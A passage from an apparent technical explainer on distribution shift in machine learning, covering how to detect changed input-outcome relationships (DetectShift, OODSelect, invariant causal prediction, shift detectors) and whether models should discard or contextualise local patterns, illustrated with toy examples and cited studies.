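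Feature attributions divide a single prediction among its inputs. For a predicted income, they might show how much a college degree raised the estimate and how much short working hours lowered it. For the table, Lyu and colleagues trained a model in each context and compared the inputs' attributions across the models. This resembles the earlier comparison of national models of school results.

Another version needs no outcomes from the target. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, *Explanation Shift* (2022) applies the source model to inputs from both contexts and tests whether the attributions differ. This can show that a new mix of inputs affects the model's predictions, but not that a relationship has changed. For example, the gift shop's boxes would produce identical attributions in January and June.

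Lyu and colleagues applied SGShift to real shifts. In 87 cases where an income model did worse in another American state, a correction to fewer than half of the inputs recovered 90% of the lost performance, and often fewer than 5% were enough. They also compared COVID-19 hospitalisations before and after the Omicron variant arrived. The input with the clearest change was respiratory failure, which became a weaker sign that a patient would need hospital care. This agrees with medical studies that found less severe lung disease with Omicron. However, SGShift can only identify inputs that are in the data. It could not have identified English proficiency for Puerto Rico, because the original income data did not record it.

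### Has the relationship changed at all?

Sometimes a developer first needs to know whether an apparent change could be due to chance. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, offer a separate statistical test for each kind of shift. Their method, DetectShift, measures all of them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The total divergence between target and source splits in two ways, like the joint probability itself:

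KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

The method estimates KL(X,Y) and KL(X) by training classifiers to tell source records from target records, with and without the outcomes respectively. Subtracting KL(X) from KL(X,Y) gives KL(Y|X), which measures how much the relationship between X and the outcomes Y has changed.

For the two towns, KL(X) is 0.83 and KL(Y|X) is 0.08, so only 9% of the total divergence comes from the changed relationship. Yet the earlier decomposition attributed 45% of the rise in error to this change. Divergence measures how much the data have changed, whether or not the change affects the model's errors, so a changed relationship can greatly reduce accuracy even when KL(Y|X) is small.

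To test whether a KL(Y|X) above zero could be due to chance, Maia Polo and colleagues pool labelled records from both contexts and estimate the relationship between inputs and outcomes. They replace the real outcomes in the target with random draws from this estimate, recalculate the divergence, and repeat this many times. If few of the simulated datasets show a divergence as large as the real one, the relationship has probably changed.

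The tests for changes in the inputs or in the frequency of outcomes keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 5%. The test for a changed relationship can exceed its chosen rate by an amount that depends on how far the estimated relationship is from the true one in the target. A poor estimate can therefore make an unchanged relationship look changed.

### What these methods need

All the methods that detect a changed relationship need outcomes from the target, which may be expensive or slow to collect. To measure an error rate of around 25% to within 3 percentage points, a developer needs about 800 labelled records, and usually more if the records are weighted unequally. Cai and colleagues designed their method for cases where the target has enough records to evaluate a model but too few to train a new one. WhyShift's procedure needed thousands of records from Puerto Rico, partly because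 it involves training a model on the target.

The inputs in the two contexts must also overlap. If every student in the first town had been connected, S would contain only connected students. Their behaviour was the same in both towns, so the method would find no changed relationship and would attribute the whole rise in error, from 0.10 to 0.34, to the change in the mix of students. Nobody could know how unconnected students would have behaved in the first town, because it had none.

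Adding inputs can remove the overlap. If the records include a currency or a postcode, the domain classifier can identify every record's country, and no shared distribution remains. Developers therefore have to leave such columns out when they compare countries. Even then, the result describes only the kinds of people found in both places, who may be a small minority in the target.

### A changed relationship or a missing variable?

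A relationship can seem to have changed because the data are missing a variable. Suppose that in both towns 70% of the unconnected students who use the library's computers submit their homework, and 10% of the other unconnected students do. In the first town one unconnected student in six uses the library, and in the second town half of them do. These figures give the 20% and 40% submission rates in the example. If the schools recorded library use, the relationship would be the same in both towns, and only the mix of students would differ. With library use as an input, the model's error in the second town would be 0.18 instead of 0.34.

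Cai and colleagues mention other possible causes, including changes in people's behaviour and in measurement errors. For example, if two states graded the severity of road accidents differently, the decomposition would show a changed relationship even if the accidents were identical. *Why did the Model Fail?* treats data quality as a separate possible cause of a drop in accuracy, but Lyu and colleagues say its method requires the developer to already know the causal links between the variables.

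A change in how common the outcome is can also alter P(Y|X), as it did in the shop clerk's training file. To check for this, Lyu and colleagues reweighted their hospital data. Correcting for the frequency of outcomes recovered less than 25% of the loss on average, and correcting for the mix of inputs recovered at most 15%. This suggests that most of the loss had another cause, although they suspect they had too few records for the input correction to work well.

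### Are changed relationships rarer in language?

Liu and colleagues conjecture that strong changes in P(Y|X) are less likely in text and images than in tables. A picture or a passage of text usually contains most of the information needed to predict the outcome, while a row of census data leaves out most of what determines a person's income. WhyShift contains no text or images, so it can't be used to test this conjecture.

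For many standard tasks, P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, is plausibly the same everywhere. A restaurant review usually makes clear whether the writer enjoyed the meal, wherever the restaurant is. But the right time to open a present depends on the country, so a question that doesn't name one leaves out information needed to answer it. In the survey of everyday norms, people in all 90 societies rated the same scenarios, so apart from sampling error, every difference between the societies' ratings was a difference in P(Y|X).

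Naming the country in the prompt supplies the missing variable, as English proficiency may have done for Puerto Rico, and it made the models' advice about local customs much more accurate. But a prompt that names Indonesia is never the same as one that names Australia, so the two countries' inputs no longer overlap. The decomposition could not then compare the countries, and any remaining errors would appear to come from unfamiliar inputs.

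The way researchers build datasets may make changed relationships seem rarer than they are. Liu and colleagues base part of their argument on the fact that people label image datasets by looking at the pictures. Annotators who label text that doesn't name a country have to assume one, and if they all live in the same place, they will probably assume the same one. The dataset will then contain only one answer to each question about manners, and testing on it won't reveal a changed relationship because nobody collected answers from elsewhere.

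## Can a local pattern be detected before the model is moved?

Developers need outcomes from the new context to trace a drop in accuracy, and they usually have none before moving a model. They can still run several checks at that stage. One uses only records from the source, others compare labelled records from several contexts, and the rest use inputs collected in the target without outcomes. Each check can expose some local patterns, but a model that passes all of them may still have learned a local pattern.

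### Does a good score at home predict a good score elsewhere?

Held-back records from the source cannot reveal a local pattern. Accuracy on them might still help a developer choose between models, if the models that do best on source data also do best elsewhere.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, each on a source dataset, and plotted each model's accuracy on the source against its accuracy on a target dataset. For many pairs of datasets the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.98 for satellite pictures when the target came from later years. For animals photographed at new locations, it was 0.88 for models that had first learned from other pictures and 0.54 for models that had not.

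The line usually runs below the diagonal, so every model loses accuracy but the ranking survives. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why. Two classes form two round clouds of points, and the move shifts the clouds and changes their width. If the direction of the shift has nothing to do with what the models learned, then with many inputs

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

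Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, 90% becomes 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The slope a is smaller when the clouds move closer together or become wider. If a = 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy in the source gets 82% in the target, and one with 95% gets 88%.

A local pattern that fails in the target breaks the condition about direction, because the change affects what the models rely on. Suppose the gift shop stocks equal numbers of red and plain boxes and compares two models. The colour model predicts that red boxes will sell within a week and plain ones won't. The no-sale model predicts that neither will. Before the festival, the colour model is right for 60% of red boxes and 70% of plain ones, or 65% overall, while the no-sale model is right 55% of the time. In June, when 30% of both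 colours sell, the colour model is right 50% of the time and the no-sale model 70%. An owner who chose by January accuracy would have chosen the worse model for June.

Miller and colleagues found a real exception when they tested models that look for tumours in tissue samples. Models with 95% accuracy at the source hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. The hospitals stained and photographed tissue differently. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found further exceptions by comparing a more varied set of models ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or source and target).

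The WhyShift benchmark shows where exceptions are likely in tabular data. Liu and colleagues plotted their models' source accuracy against target accuracy, and an early version of their paper also covers the move from California to South Dakota.

| Prediction and move | Share of loss from changed relationship | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 0% | 0.84 |
| Health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 0.75 |
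| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 0.38 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 65% | 0.50 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 100% | 0.51 |

The line fits well in the two cases where a different mix of people caused most of the loss, and poorly or moderately in the other six. Among those six, the share of the loss caused by a changed relationship does not reliably predict the fit. That share is 100% in the taxi data and 60% in the accident data, yet the line fits the taxi data far better.

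Calculating this R² requires outcomes from the target, so a developer cannot know in advance whether the line will hold. Even a perfect line would preserve only the ranking. Miller (2022) notes in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that scores often drop a great deal even when the order of the models stays the same. Source accuracy can therefore help a developer choose a model, but it does not guarantee that the chosen model will be good enough.

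### Averages that hide a reversal

A strong correlation between source and target accuracy can also hide a large group of cases on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to predict whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. They tested the models on 71,433 X-rays from another hospital system. The correlation between source and target accuracy across models was 0.86.

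The researchers then searched for X-rays on which this correlation was as low as possible. Their method, OODSelect, gives each X-ray a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps until it has a subset of the required size. They selected the X-rays with some models and measured the correlation with others, so the subset could not merely reflect the quirks of particular models. On a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60.

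Switching models can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for most patients. Suppose model A predicts correctly for 70% of the patients in a group that makes up 77% of the total, and for 50% of the rest. Model B predicts correctly for 67% of that group and 90% of the rest. B has the higher overall accuracy, 72% against 65%, but A is more accurate for the larger group.

Salaudeen and colleagues found such subsets in all seven of their test settings. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (about −0.3 or lower) made up 6% of a set of sketches, 25% of a set of wildlife photographs, about half of a set of online comments and about three quarters of the X-rays. In Jarvis's MIT article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent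 of the new data". The percentages could be read that way, but it is a strong reading, because a correlation of −0.3 across hundreds of models is a weak tendency and does not mean that the best model ranks last.

The subsets are not just collections of hard cases. The correlation was near zero on the pictures that models most often got wrong, and it stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen pictures. A simpler explanation, that better models call more X-rays abnormal, cannot explain much. That tendency would help with abnormal pictures and hurt with normal ones, but normal X-rays made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the whole set.

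Local patterns may not have caused every reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make source and target accuracy move in opposite directions. OODSelect also needs hundreds of trained models and outcomes from the target, so it is a tool for people who build benchmarks. A developer can borrow the idea with less effort by reporting accuracy separately for groups that matter, such as patients with disease of the pleura (the lining of the lungs), for whom the models with better overall results did worse.

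The result also affects which benchmarks can test for local patterns. If every improvement in the source also brings an improvement in the target, the benchmark doesn't penalize a model for relying on a local pattern. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore recommend prioritizing datasets where this relationship fails (*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, 2025).

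### Leaving out a whole country or year

A developer with labelled records from several contexts, such as countries, can simulate moving the model to a new one. In a held-out-context test, the developer trains the model on all the contexts except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each context. The usual alternative is a random split, in which the developer shuffles all the records and holds back, say, a fifth of them for testing. Every country then appears in both the training and test data, so the model can use whatever it has learned about each country's customs.

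Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, compared the two tests on 6,404 maize yields from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. The inputs came from satellite pictures, and some models also had rainfall records. Adjei combined three ways of describing this information with three prediction methods. For predictions, R² compares the model's squared error with that of a constant guess:

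R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error from always predicting the average of the test records)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the model did worse than the constant guess. With a random split, the nine combinations scored between 0.17 and 0.30. When Adjei left out each country in turn, all nine scores were negative, between −0.09 and −0.03.

Under the random split, a model can improve its score by recognising the country. Average yields ranged from 1,256 kilograms per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. A calculation from Adjei's averages gives an R² of about 0.27 for a model that identifies each record's country and always predicts that country's average. Such a model would have learned nothing about why one field does better than its neighbour. The best score under the random split was only slightly higher, at 0.30. That is no evidence that the models did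 much more than this, though it doesn't prove that they worked this way. A model that relied on country averages would have no average to use for a country left out of training.

The models had still learned something that carried over, because for every country the best of them made smaller errors than a baseline that predicted the average yield of the other four. The scores remained negative when Adjei removed Nigeria, whose records were regional figures instead of measurements from individual fields.

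Even a held-out-country test can mislead if a developer reports only the overall score. The combination with the best overall R², −0.03, averaged −0.47 when Adjei scored each country separately. The overall score compares the model's errors with the variation across all five countries, which includes the large gaps between their averages, so the same errors look smaller. A ministry needs the score for its own country, and the scores varied a lot between countries, so a developer should report each of them.

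Near-copies in the data, which have nothing to do with local customs, can also make a random split too easy. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) is an extreme case because it uses a table in which each crop and year appears nine times. XGBoost, a popular method, scored an R² of 0.994 with a random split and −0.204 when the researchers left out whole years. Much of this difference comes from copies of the test records in the training data.

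*Beyond Group Splits* (2026) separates the two effects better. Its model estimates from photographs how many days an avocado has left. With a random split, which puts pictures of the same avocado in both training and test data, the typical error was 2.42 days. It rose to 3.07 days when the researchers held back whole avocados, and to 4.68 days when they held back a whole set of storage conditions. Recognising individual avocados accounts for roughly 0.7 days of the increase, and the new storage conditions for another 1.6.

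The difference can be small. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tested a model that identifies poor areas in Sri Lanka from phone and satellite data. Its recall, the share of poor areas it found, was 87.0% with a random split and 82.9% when neighbouring areas were kept together. But the results varied considerably when each of the nine provinces was left out in turn.

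*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for researchers in medicine and applied fields, recommends deciding what will be new when people use the model, such as a patient, a device or a hospital, and holding back whole units of that kind for testing. For a model that will run next year, the new unit is a future period. Testing on 2024 after training on 2023 and 2025 is too easy, because the model can learn from what happened afterwards. Forward chaining avoids this by training on records up to a date, testing on the next period, then moving the date forward. As with the dated language tasks, the result for the latest period deserves more attention than the average.

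The guide also warns that a test by hospital is very uncertain when there are only a few hospitals. Similarly, a test by country gives only five results if there are five countries, even if each contains thousands of fields. If the developer also uses those results to choose between models, the chosen model's score will be too high, and a fair test needs another country whose data was not used in the choice.

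The contexts have to differ from one another in the same way the target will differ from them. If all the gift shop's records come from festival towns in the weeks before Lunar New Year, leaving out each town in turn will only confirm the pattern. Including a town that does not celebrate would show that the pattern is local, provided the owner looks at that town's result and not just the average.

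A developer may not know whether a context is new to a model that was trained on web data. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models of this kind without further training and found mostly strong positive correlations, even on the subsets where their own models showed a reversal. They do not take this as a sign of robustness, because the web data may have included the test pictures.

### Testing whether an effect is the same everywhere

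A held-out-context test gives a score for the whole model. To find out which pattern is local, a developer can estimate the effect of each input separately in each context and test whether the estimates agree. Suppose the owner of the gift shop now has sales from both January and June, and every estimate has a standard error (its typical error due to chance) of 0.05:

| Input | Effect on the chance of a sale, January | Effect, June | z |
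|---|---|---|---|
| Red wrapping | 0.30 | 0.00 | 4.2 |
| Price one dollar higher | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.3 |

The statistic z divides the difference between the two effects by the standard error of that difference:

z = |b₁ − b₂| / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For red wrapping, z is 0.30 / √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.30 / 0.071 = 4.2. If the true effects were equal, z would exceed 1.96 about 5% of the time and 4.2 about once in 40,000 times, so the owner can be confident that the effect of red wrapping changed. For price, z is 0.02 / 0.071 = 0.3, a difference that chance could easily produce.

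That does not prove the effect of price is the same. If the true effect had halved, from −0.20 to −0.10, this test would still miss the change about seven times in ten. A standard error of 0.05 requires roughly 180 boxes of each colour in each month, and halving that error would take four times as many. Testing many inputs also makes false alarms common. Among 100 inputs whose effects never change, about five will exceed 1.96 by chance.

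### Invariant causal prediction

Testing one input at a time also has a deeper problem, because the effect of an input depends on which other inputs the model includes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, deal with this by testing whole sets of inputs. They assume that some set S* predicts the outcome in the same way in every context e. In the linear case, leaving out the constant,

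Y^e = X^e γ* + ε^e

The weights γ* are zero for every input outside S*. The remaining error ε^e has the same distribution in every context and is independent of the inputs in S*. The inputs themselves can be distributed in any way. If no context interferes directly with the outcome, and no hidden variable affects both it and the inputs, the direct causes of the outcome form such a set. The method then works as follows:

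1. Divide the records by context.
2. For every possible set of inputs, including the empty set, test whether one set of weights fits all the contexts and leaves errors with the same distribution.
3. Keep every set that passes.
4. Report only the inputs that appear in all the sets that passed.

The last step limits false discoveries. A 5% test wrongly rejects the true set S* at most 5% of the time. Whenever S* passes, the method reports no inputs outside S*, because it reports only those that appear in every passing set.

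For example, suppose an owner wants to predict how many boxes a shop sells in a day and has records from two towns with different prices. The inputs are the price and the number of paper bags used at the till. Price affects sales, whereas bags are a result of them. Given enough records, the tests come out like this:

| Inputs in the set | Bags free in both towns | One town charges for bags |
|---|---|---|
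| None | Fails | Fails |
| Price | Passes | Passes |
| Bags | Fails | Fails |
| Price and bags | Passes | Fails |

The empty set fails because the towns have different prices and therefore different sales. Bags alone fail because the same number of bags goes with different sales when prices differ. When one town charges for bags, customers there take fewer for the same number of boxes, so the set with both inputs fails as well. In both columns, price is the only input that appears in every passing set, so the method reports price.

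The left column shows that a model can pass the test and still rely on a local pattern. A model that uses price and bags predicts equally well in both towns, so it passes, but it will go wrong in a third town that charges for bags. The test could only compare the towns in the data, and both happened to have the same bag policy. Reporting only the inputs common to all passing sets gives some protection, but sometimes leaves no inputs to report. If the two towns were identical, for example, even the empty set would pass, and the method would report nothing.

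Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with data from experiments that switched off individual genes. One gene's activity varied more in these experiments than in ordinary cells, so the empty set of predictors failed. After the researchers accounted for a second gene's activity, they could no longer detect a difference between the two conditions. *Discussion of "Causal inference using invariant prediction"* (2016), a comment on the paper, notes that the output of any method for finding causes is hard to check with the data at hand. Geneticists can run new experiments to check it, but a developer preparing to enter a new country rarely has an equivalent.

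The method is also less suited to local customs than to differences in inputs. Before Lunar New Year, customers respond differently to the same red box, so the custom changes the outcome directly. If the records contain only colour and price, no set of inputs will pass once there is enough data, because neither input accounts for the change between January and June. That result is still useful because it is a sign that a variable is missing. An invariant set could exist if the records also had a column for the festival and one for red boxes in festival weeks. But each added column doubles the number of possible sets, and 20 inputs already give more than a million.

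### Inputs from the target, without outcomes

Before a move, a developer can often collect inputs from the target, such as photographs of shelves or the records of patients whose diagnosis is not yet known. A two-sample test compares them with inputs from the source and estimates how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. One common measure for this is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

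MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose two boxes have a similarity of 1 if they are the same colour and 0 if they aren't. The source shelf is half red and the target shelf is 80% red. The average similarity is 0.50 within the source, 0.68 within the target and 0.50 between them, so MMD² = 0.50 + 0.68 − 1.00 = 0.18. It would be 0 if both shelves had the same mix. To see whether 0.18 could be due to chance, the developer can shuffle the boxes between the two shelves many times and recalculate MMD² each time.

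The domain classifier described earlier can also test whether the inputs differ. If it can tell new source records from new target records more accurately than chance, the inputs must differ. For these two shelves, the best rule is to label every red box "target" and every plain box "source". This rule correctly labels 80% of the target boxes and 50% of the source boxes, an average of 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

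Neither method can detect concept shift that occurs alone, because the shelf can look the same in June as in January while sales differ. Suppose the shelf looks the same as in January in two possible Junes, but a summer festival keeps sales of red boxes at 60% in the first, while they fall to 30% in the second. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate in the first June will also sound an alarm only 5% of the time in the second, when the model is badly wrong. More boxes or a better classifier would not change this.

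A detector can also sound an alarm when the model is fine:

| June shelf | Red boxes that sell | Detector | Model's estimate of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half red | 60% | Silent | Right |
| Half red | 30% | Silent | Wrong |
| 80% red | 60% | Alarm | Right |
| 80% red | 30% | Alarm | Wrong |

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) argue in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that checking the inputs is still worthwhile. A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes without any change in the inputs is a special case, and developers shouldn't assume it without a reason. Countries and seasons that differ in their customs usually differ in other ways too. An alarm is therefore a good reason to collect some outcomes before relying on the model. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the relationship is the same.

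Further assumptions can make unlabelled data more informative. If a developer knows that only the frequency of outcomes has changed, they can detect the change from the model's predictions alone. If only the mix of inputs has changed, a detector can give more weight to shifts towards cases that were difficult for the model in the source. But both assumptions rule out the kind of change that makes a true pattern false.

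Raw pictures are hard to compare, so developers often compare the model's internal descriptions of them instead. Cobb and Van Looveren warn that such a description tends to drop whatever did not help predict the outcome in the source. If a greeting on a receipt was useless for prediction in January but became informative in June, a detector that relies on the model's description might miss it.

### Changes that everyone expects

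Some differences between old and new inputs are normal. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that identifies animals in photographs. Its training data contain pictures from both day and night, so any batch from a single night will differ from them. An ordinary test for such differences would raise an alarm every night, and its users would soon ignore it. Measuring the model's accuracy instead would not solve this, because accuracy may also vary predictably with the light.

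In earlier work, the same researchers proposed a detector that lets the user name a context variable, such as the time of day. It raises an alert only when inputs differ from earlier ones in a way that this variable does not explain. The detector would in effect compare night pictures with earlier night pictures, and it would still flag a faulty camera. For a model that examines skin lesions, the variable could be age, because patients of different ages tend to come at different times of day.

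The gift shop's detector could account for the season. If the shelf is normally 80% red before the festival and 20% red for the rest of the year, an 80% red shelf is expected in January but suspicious in June. The owner needs at least one earlier festival in the ledger to make this comparison. The detector still uses only inputs, so if customers stop wanting red boxes while the owner stocks the usual number, it won't detect the change.

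A detector that runs continuously also repeats its test many times. If it tests a separate batch of records each day with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Many systems instead compare overlapping batches, so today's result is close to yesterday's. In experiments by Cobb and Van Looveren, false alarms in such systems were far rarer than the chosen limit, which means the detectors were less sensitive to real changes than the limit would have allowed.

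When a model is moved to a new country, using the country as the context variable would defeat the purpose, because it would explain every difference and there are no earlier records from that country to compare with the new ones. A developer can allow for things that vary in both places, such as the season or patients' ages, and treat any remaining difference as a reason to collect outcomes in the new country.

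## Should a model discard local patterns or learn where each applies?

Once a test has shown that red boxes sell well only before Lunar New Year, the owner of the gift shop can either stop using colour to predict sales or add a column for the festival so that the model learns when colour matters. The first option requires no information about a new town. The second gives better predictions, but only where she knows whether people celebrate the festival.

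### The case for discarding them

If a model uses only relationships that are the same everywhere, a new context cannot mislead it. The price is accuracy in contexts where the discarded pattern holds. A small simulation in Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, makes the trade visible. In a simplified version, two unrelated inputs x and r produce the outcome:

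y = x + s·r + noise

The inputs and the noise each have a variance of 1. The effect of x never changes. The effect of r, written s, is 1 in the training data but may be different in the target. The average squared errors are then:

| Effect of r in the target | Model without r | Model with r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2.00 | 5.00 |

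Keeping r helps prediction as long as r retains more than half of its effect, but hurts it badly if the effect reverses. Machlanski and colleagues simulated the first and last cases and found the same order. They call r a non-causal input, but in their formula it helps to produce y, so it is more like the red wrapping, a cause whose effect changes. Their simulation therefore supports dropping unstable inputs, whether or not they are causes.

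### Invariant risk minimisation

A developer doesn't always know which inputs are unstable, and in a photograph no single input corresponds to "background". Invariant causal prediction, described earlier, tests every possible set of inputs, which is impossible with thousands of pixels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method from 2019, instead trains a network to build a description φ(X) of each case from which one rule f predicts equally well in all contexts. If R_e is the average error in context e, IRM minimises

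Σ_e R_e(f∘φ)

on the condition that f is the best possible rule for that description in every training context. In symbols, R_e(f∘φ) ≤ R_e(g∘φ) for every other rule g and every training context e. Without the condition, this would be ordinary training.

Researchers often illustrate IRM with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits sorted into two classes and artificially coloured. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every context, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training context and 80% in another, but only 10% in the target. Ordinary training favours colour, which is right for 85% of the pooled training digits. IRM's condition rules colour out, because the best estimate of the probability that colour matches the label is 0.9 in one context and 0.8 in the other, and no single rule can give both. Shape satisfies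 the condition and would still be right 75% of the time in the target.

This works only if the local pattern differs between the training contexts. If colour matched the class 90% of the time in both contexts, colour would satisfy the condition too. Some informative relationship must also stay the same across the training contexts and the target. The gift shop may have no such relationship, because sales change between January and June whether or not the model uses colour.

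The strongest guarantee concerns models built only on direct causes. As Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, it holds when the data include every direct cause of the outcome and the target changes only the inputs, not the way they produce the outcome. No other model then has a smaller worst-case error across input changes of any size. But the model may still have a large error in the places where people actually use it.

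Even on Colored MNIST, the theory has been hard to apply. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ordinary training and other methods for new contexts scored at most 10.5% in the target, about what a model gets by following colour. Part of the difficulty is choosing between versions of a model. On held-back pictures from the training contexts, a model that follows colour scores 85% and one that follows shape scores 75%, so a developer who picks the model with the highest score will pick the wrong one. The paper's method weakened the link between colour and class in both the training pictures and the pictures used to choose between versions, and reached 69.7% in the target.

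### Causes against all inputs

Nastl and Hardt tested whether models trained on the causes of an outcome do better in new contexts, using 16 real tasks such as predicting income, diabetes or voting. They used existing research to sort each task's inputs by whether they were likely to be causes. In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking counted as causal. Obesity and diet were "arguably causal", because people also change what they eat after a diagnosis. Heart disease and high blood pressure were probably consequences. They then trained models on the causal inputs, on the causal and arguably causal inputs together, and on all the inputs.

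In all 16 tasks, models that used all the inputs had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the context where they were trained and in the new one. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less than the causal models' accuracy. The causal models often predicted the most common answer for nearly everyone.

The comparison was unfair to the causal models in some tasks. In the two based on intensive care records, the researchers classed only five of the 7,491 available inputs as causal. A model with so little information would do badly anywhere, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about its stability. The drop in accuracy in a new setting is a fairer test. If causal inputs made models more stable, that drop should be smaller, but Nastl and Hardt did not find this. In one of the intensive care tasks, the causal model did lose less accuracy, but only by giving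 the most common answer.

Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal inputs also improved accuracy in the new context in all five tasks that had such inputs. Models that used only these consequences did no better in the training context than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

IRM and four similar methods did not solve the problem either. They need at least two training contexts, which eight of the tasks provided. None of them beat ordinary training on the arguably causal inputs in any of those eight tasks. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it.

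Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of inputs per task. Only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, had subsets that clearly beat the full set in the new context. All these subsets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill surely affects whether a student gets the answer right, so the model improved by dropping a cause. The researchers compare this with smaller classes, which improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

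They suggest one reason why using every input works. If contexts differ only in their mix of cases, the best yes-or-no answer for each kind of case is the same everywhere, and more inputs help find it. They measured accuracy, so some changes in the relationship would not show up either, as in the homework example, where the best yes-or-no answer stayed the same.

### When a hidden variable reverses the pattern

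Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer another explanation, a hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome. In one of their simulations, the hidden variable U has a different average in each context and

X = 0.3U + noise
Y = X − 2U + noise

To make this concrete, suppose X is how much a shop advertises, Y is its sales and U is the strength of its competition, all measured from an average of zero. Advertising increases sales. Competition reduces sales and also leads shops to advertise more. Let competition be −2 for every shop in town A and 2 for every shop in town B, let advertising vary within each town with a standard deviation of 1, and ignore the noise in Y:

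| Records | Average advertising | Average sales | Change in sales per extra unit of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | −0.6 | 3.4 | +1 |
| Town B | 0.6 | −3.4 | +1 |
| Both towns pooled | 0 | 0 | −0.76 |

In each town, shops that advertise more sell more, but in the pooled records they sell less, because most of the heavy advertisers are in the town with strong competition. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A model trained on the pooled records would recommend that every shop advertise less.

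In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM and two other methods designed for new contexts also learned the wrong sign. They failed because, as with the two towns, no single rule is best everywhere. The right rule is "sales = advertising + 4" in A and "sales = advertising − 4" in B. The problem is worse if the developer allows only lines through zero, because the best slope in each town is then −0.76, so the reversed rule satisfies IRM's condition.

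Information about the context restores the right sign. Let m be the average advertising in a shop's town, which is −0.6 in A and 0.6 in B. A linear model with both X and m as inputs learns

Y = X − 6.67m

which is exactly right in both towns. It also works in a new town where competition is 4. Average advertising there is 1.2, so the model predicts sales of 1.2 − 8 = −6.8 for an average shop, which is correct. The pooled model predicts −0.9. Calculating m requires only the advertising figures from the new town, not its sales.

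The model succeeds only if m is a reliable sign of competition. If shops in a third town advertise heavily because newspaper ads are cheap there, the model will predict poor sales for no good reason. The link between the context information and the hidden variable must also be general.

In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the hidden variable U also varied within each context, which a town average cannot capture. Adding the averages and similar statistics corrected the sign, but substantial errors remained. Adding inputs that reflected U for each individual record reduced the errors further. English proficiency may have been such an input when Liu and colleagues moved an income model from California to Puerto Rico.

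### What their theorem assumes

Reddy and colleagues also give a general result. The mutual information I(A;B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Ŷ be the model's prediction and C the context. Then

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ(X);Y|C) − I(φ(X);Y|Ŷ)

The left side is how much information the predictions contain about the outcomes. The first term on the right is how much information the model's description contains about outcomes within each context, and the second is how much of the description's information is not used in the predictions. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn the relationships specific to each context.

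They assume that a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the outcome, and that its distribution differs between contexts. They also assume that either the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs, but not a mixture of the two. The proof needs more than this. When the inputs cause the outcome, it relies on two inequalities:

I(φ(X);C|Y) ≥ I(φ(X);C) and I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;C|φ(X))

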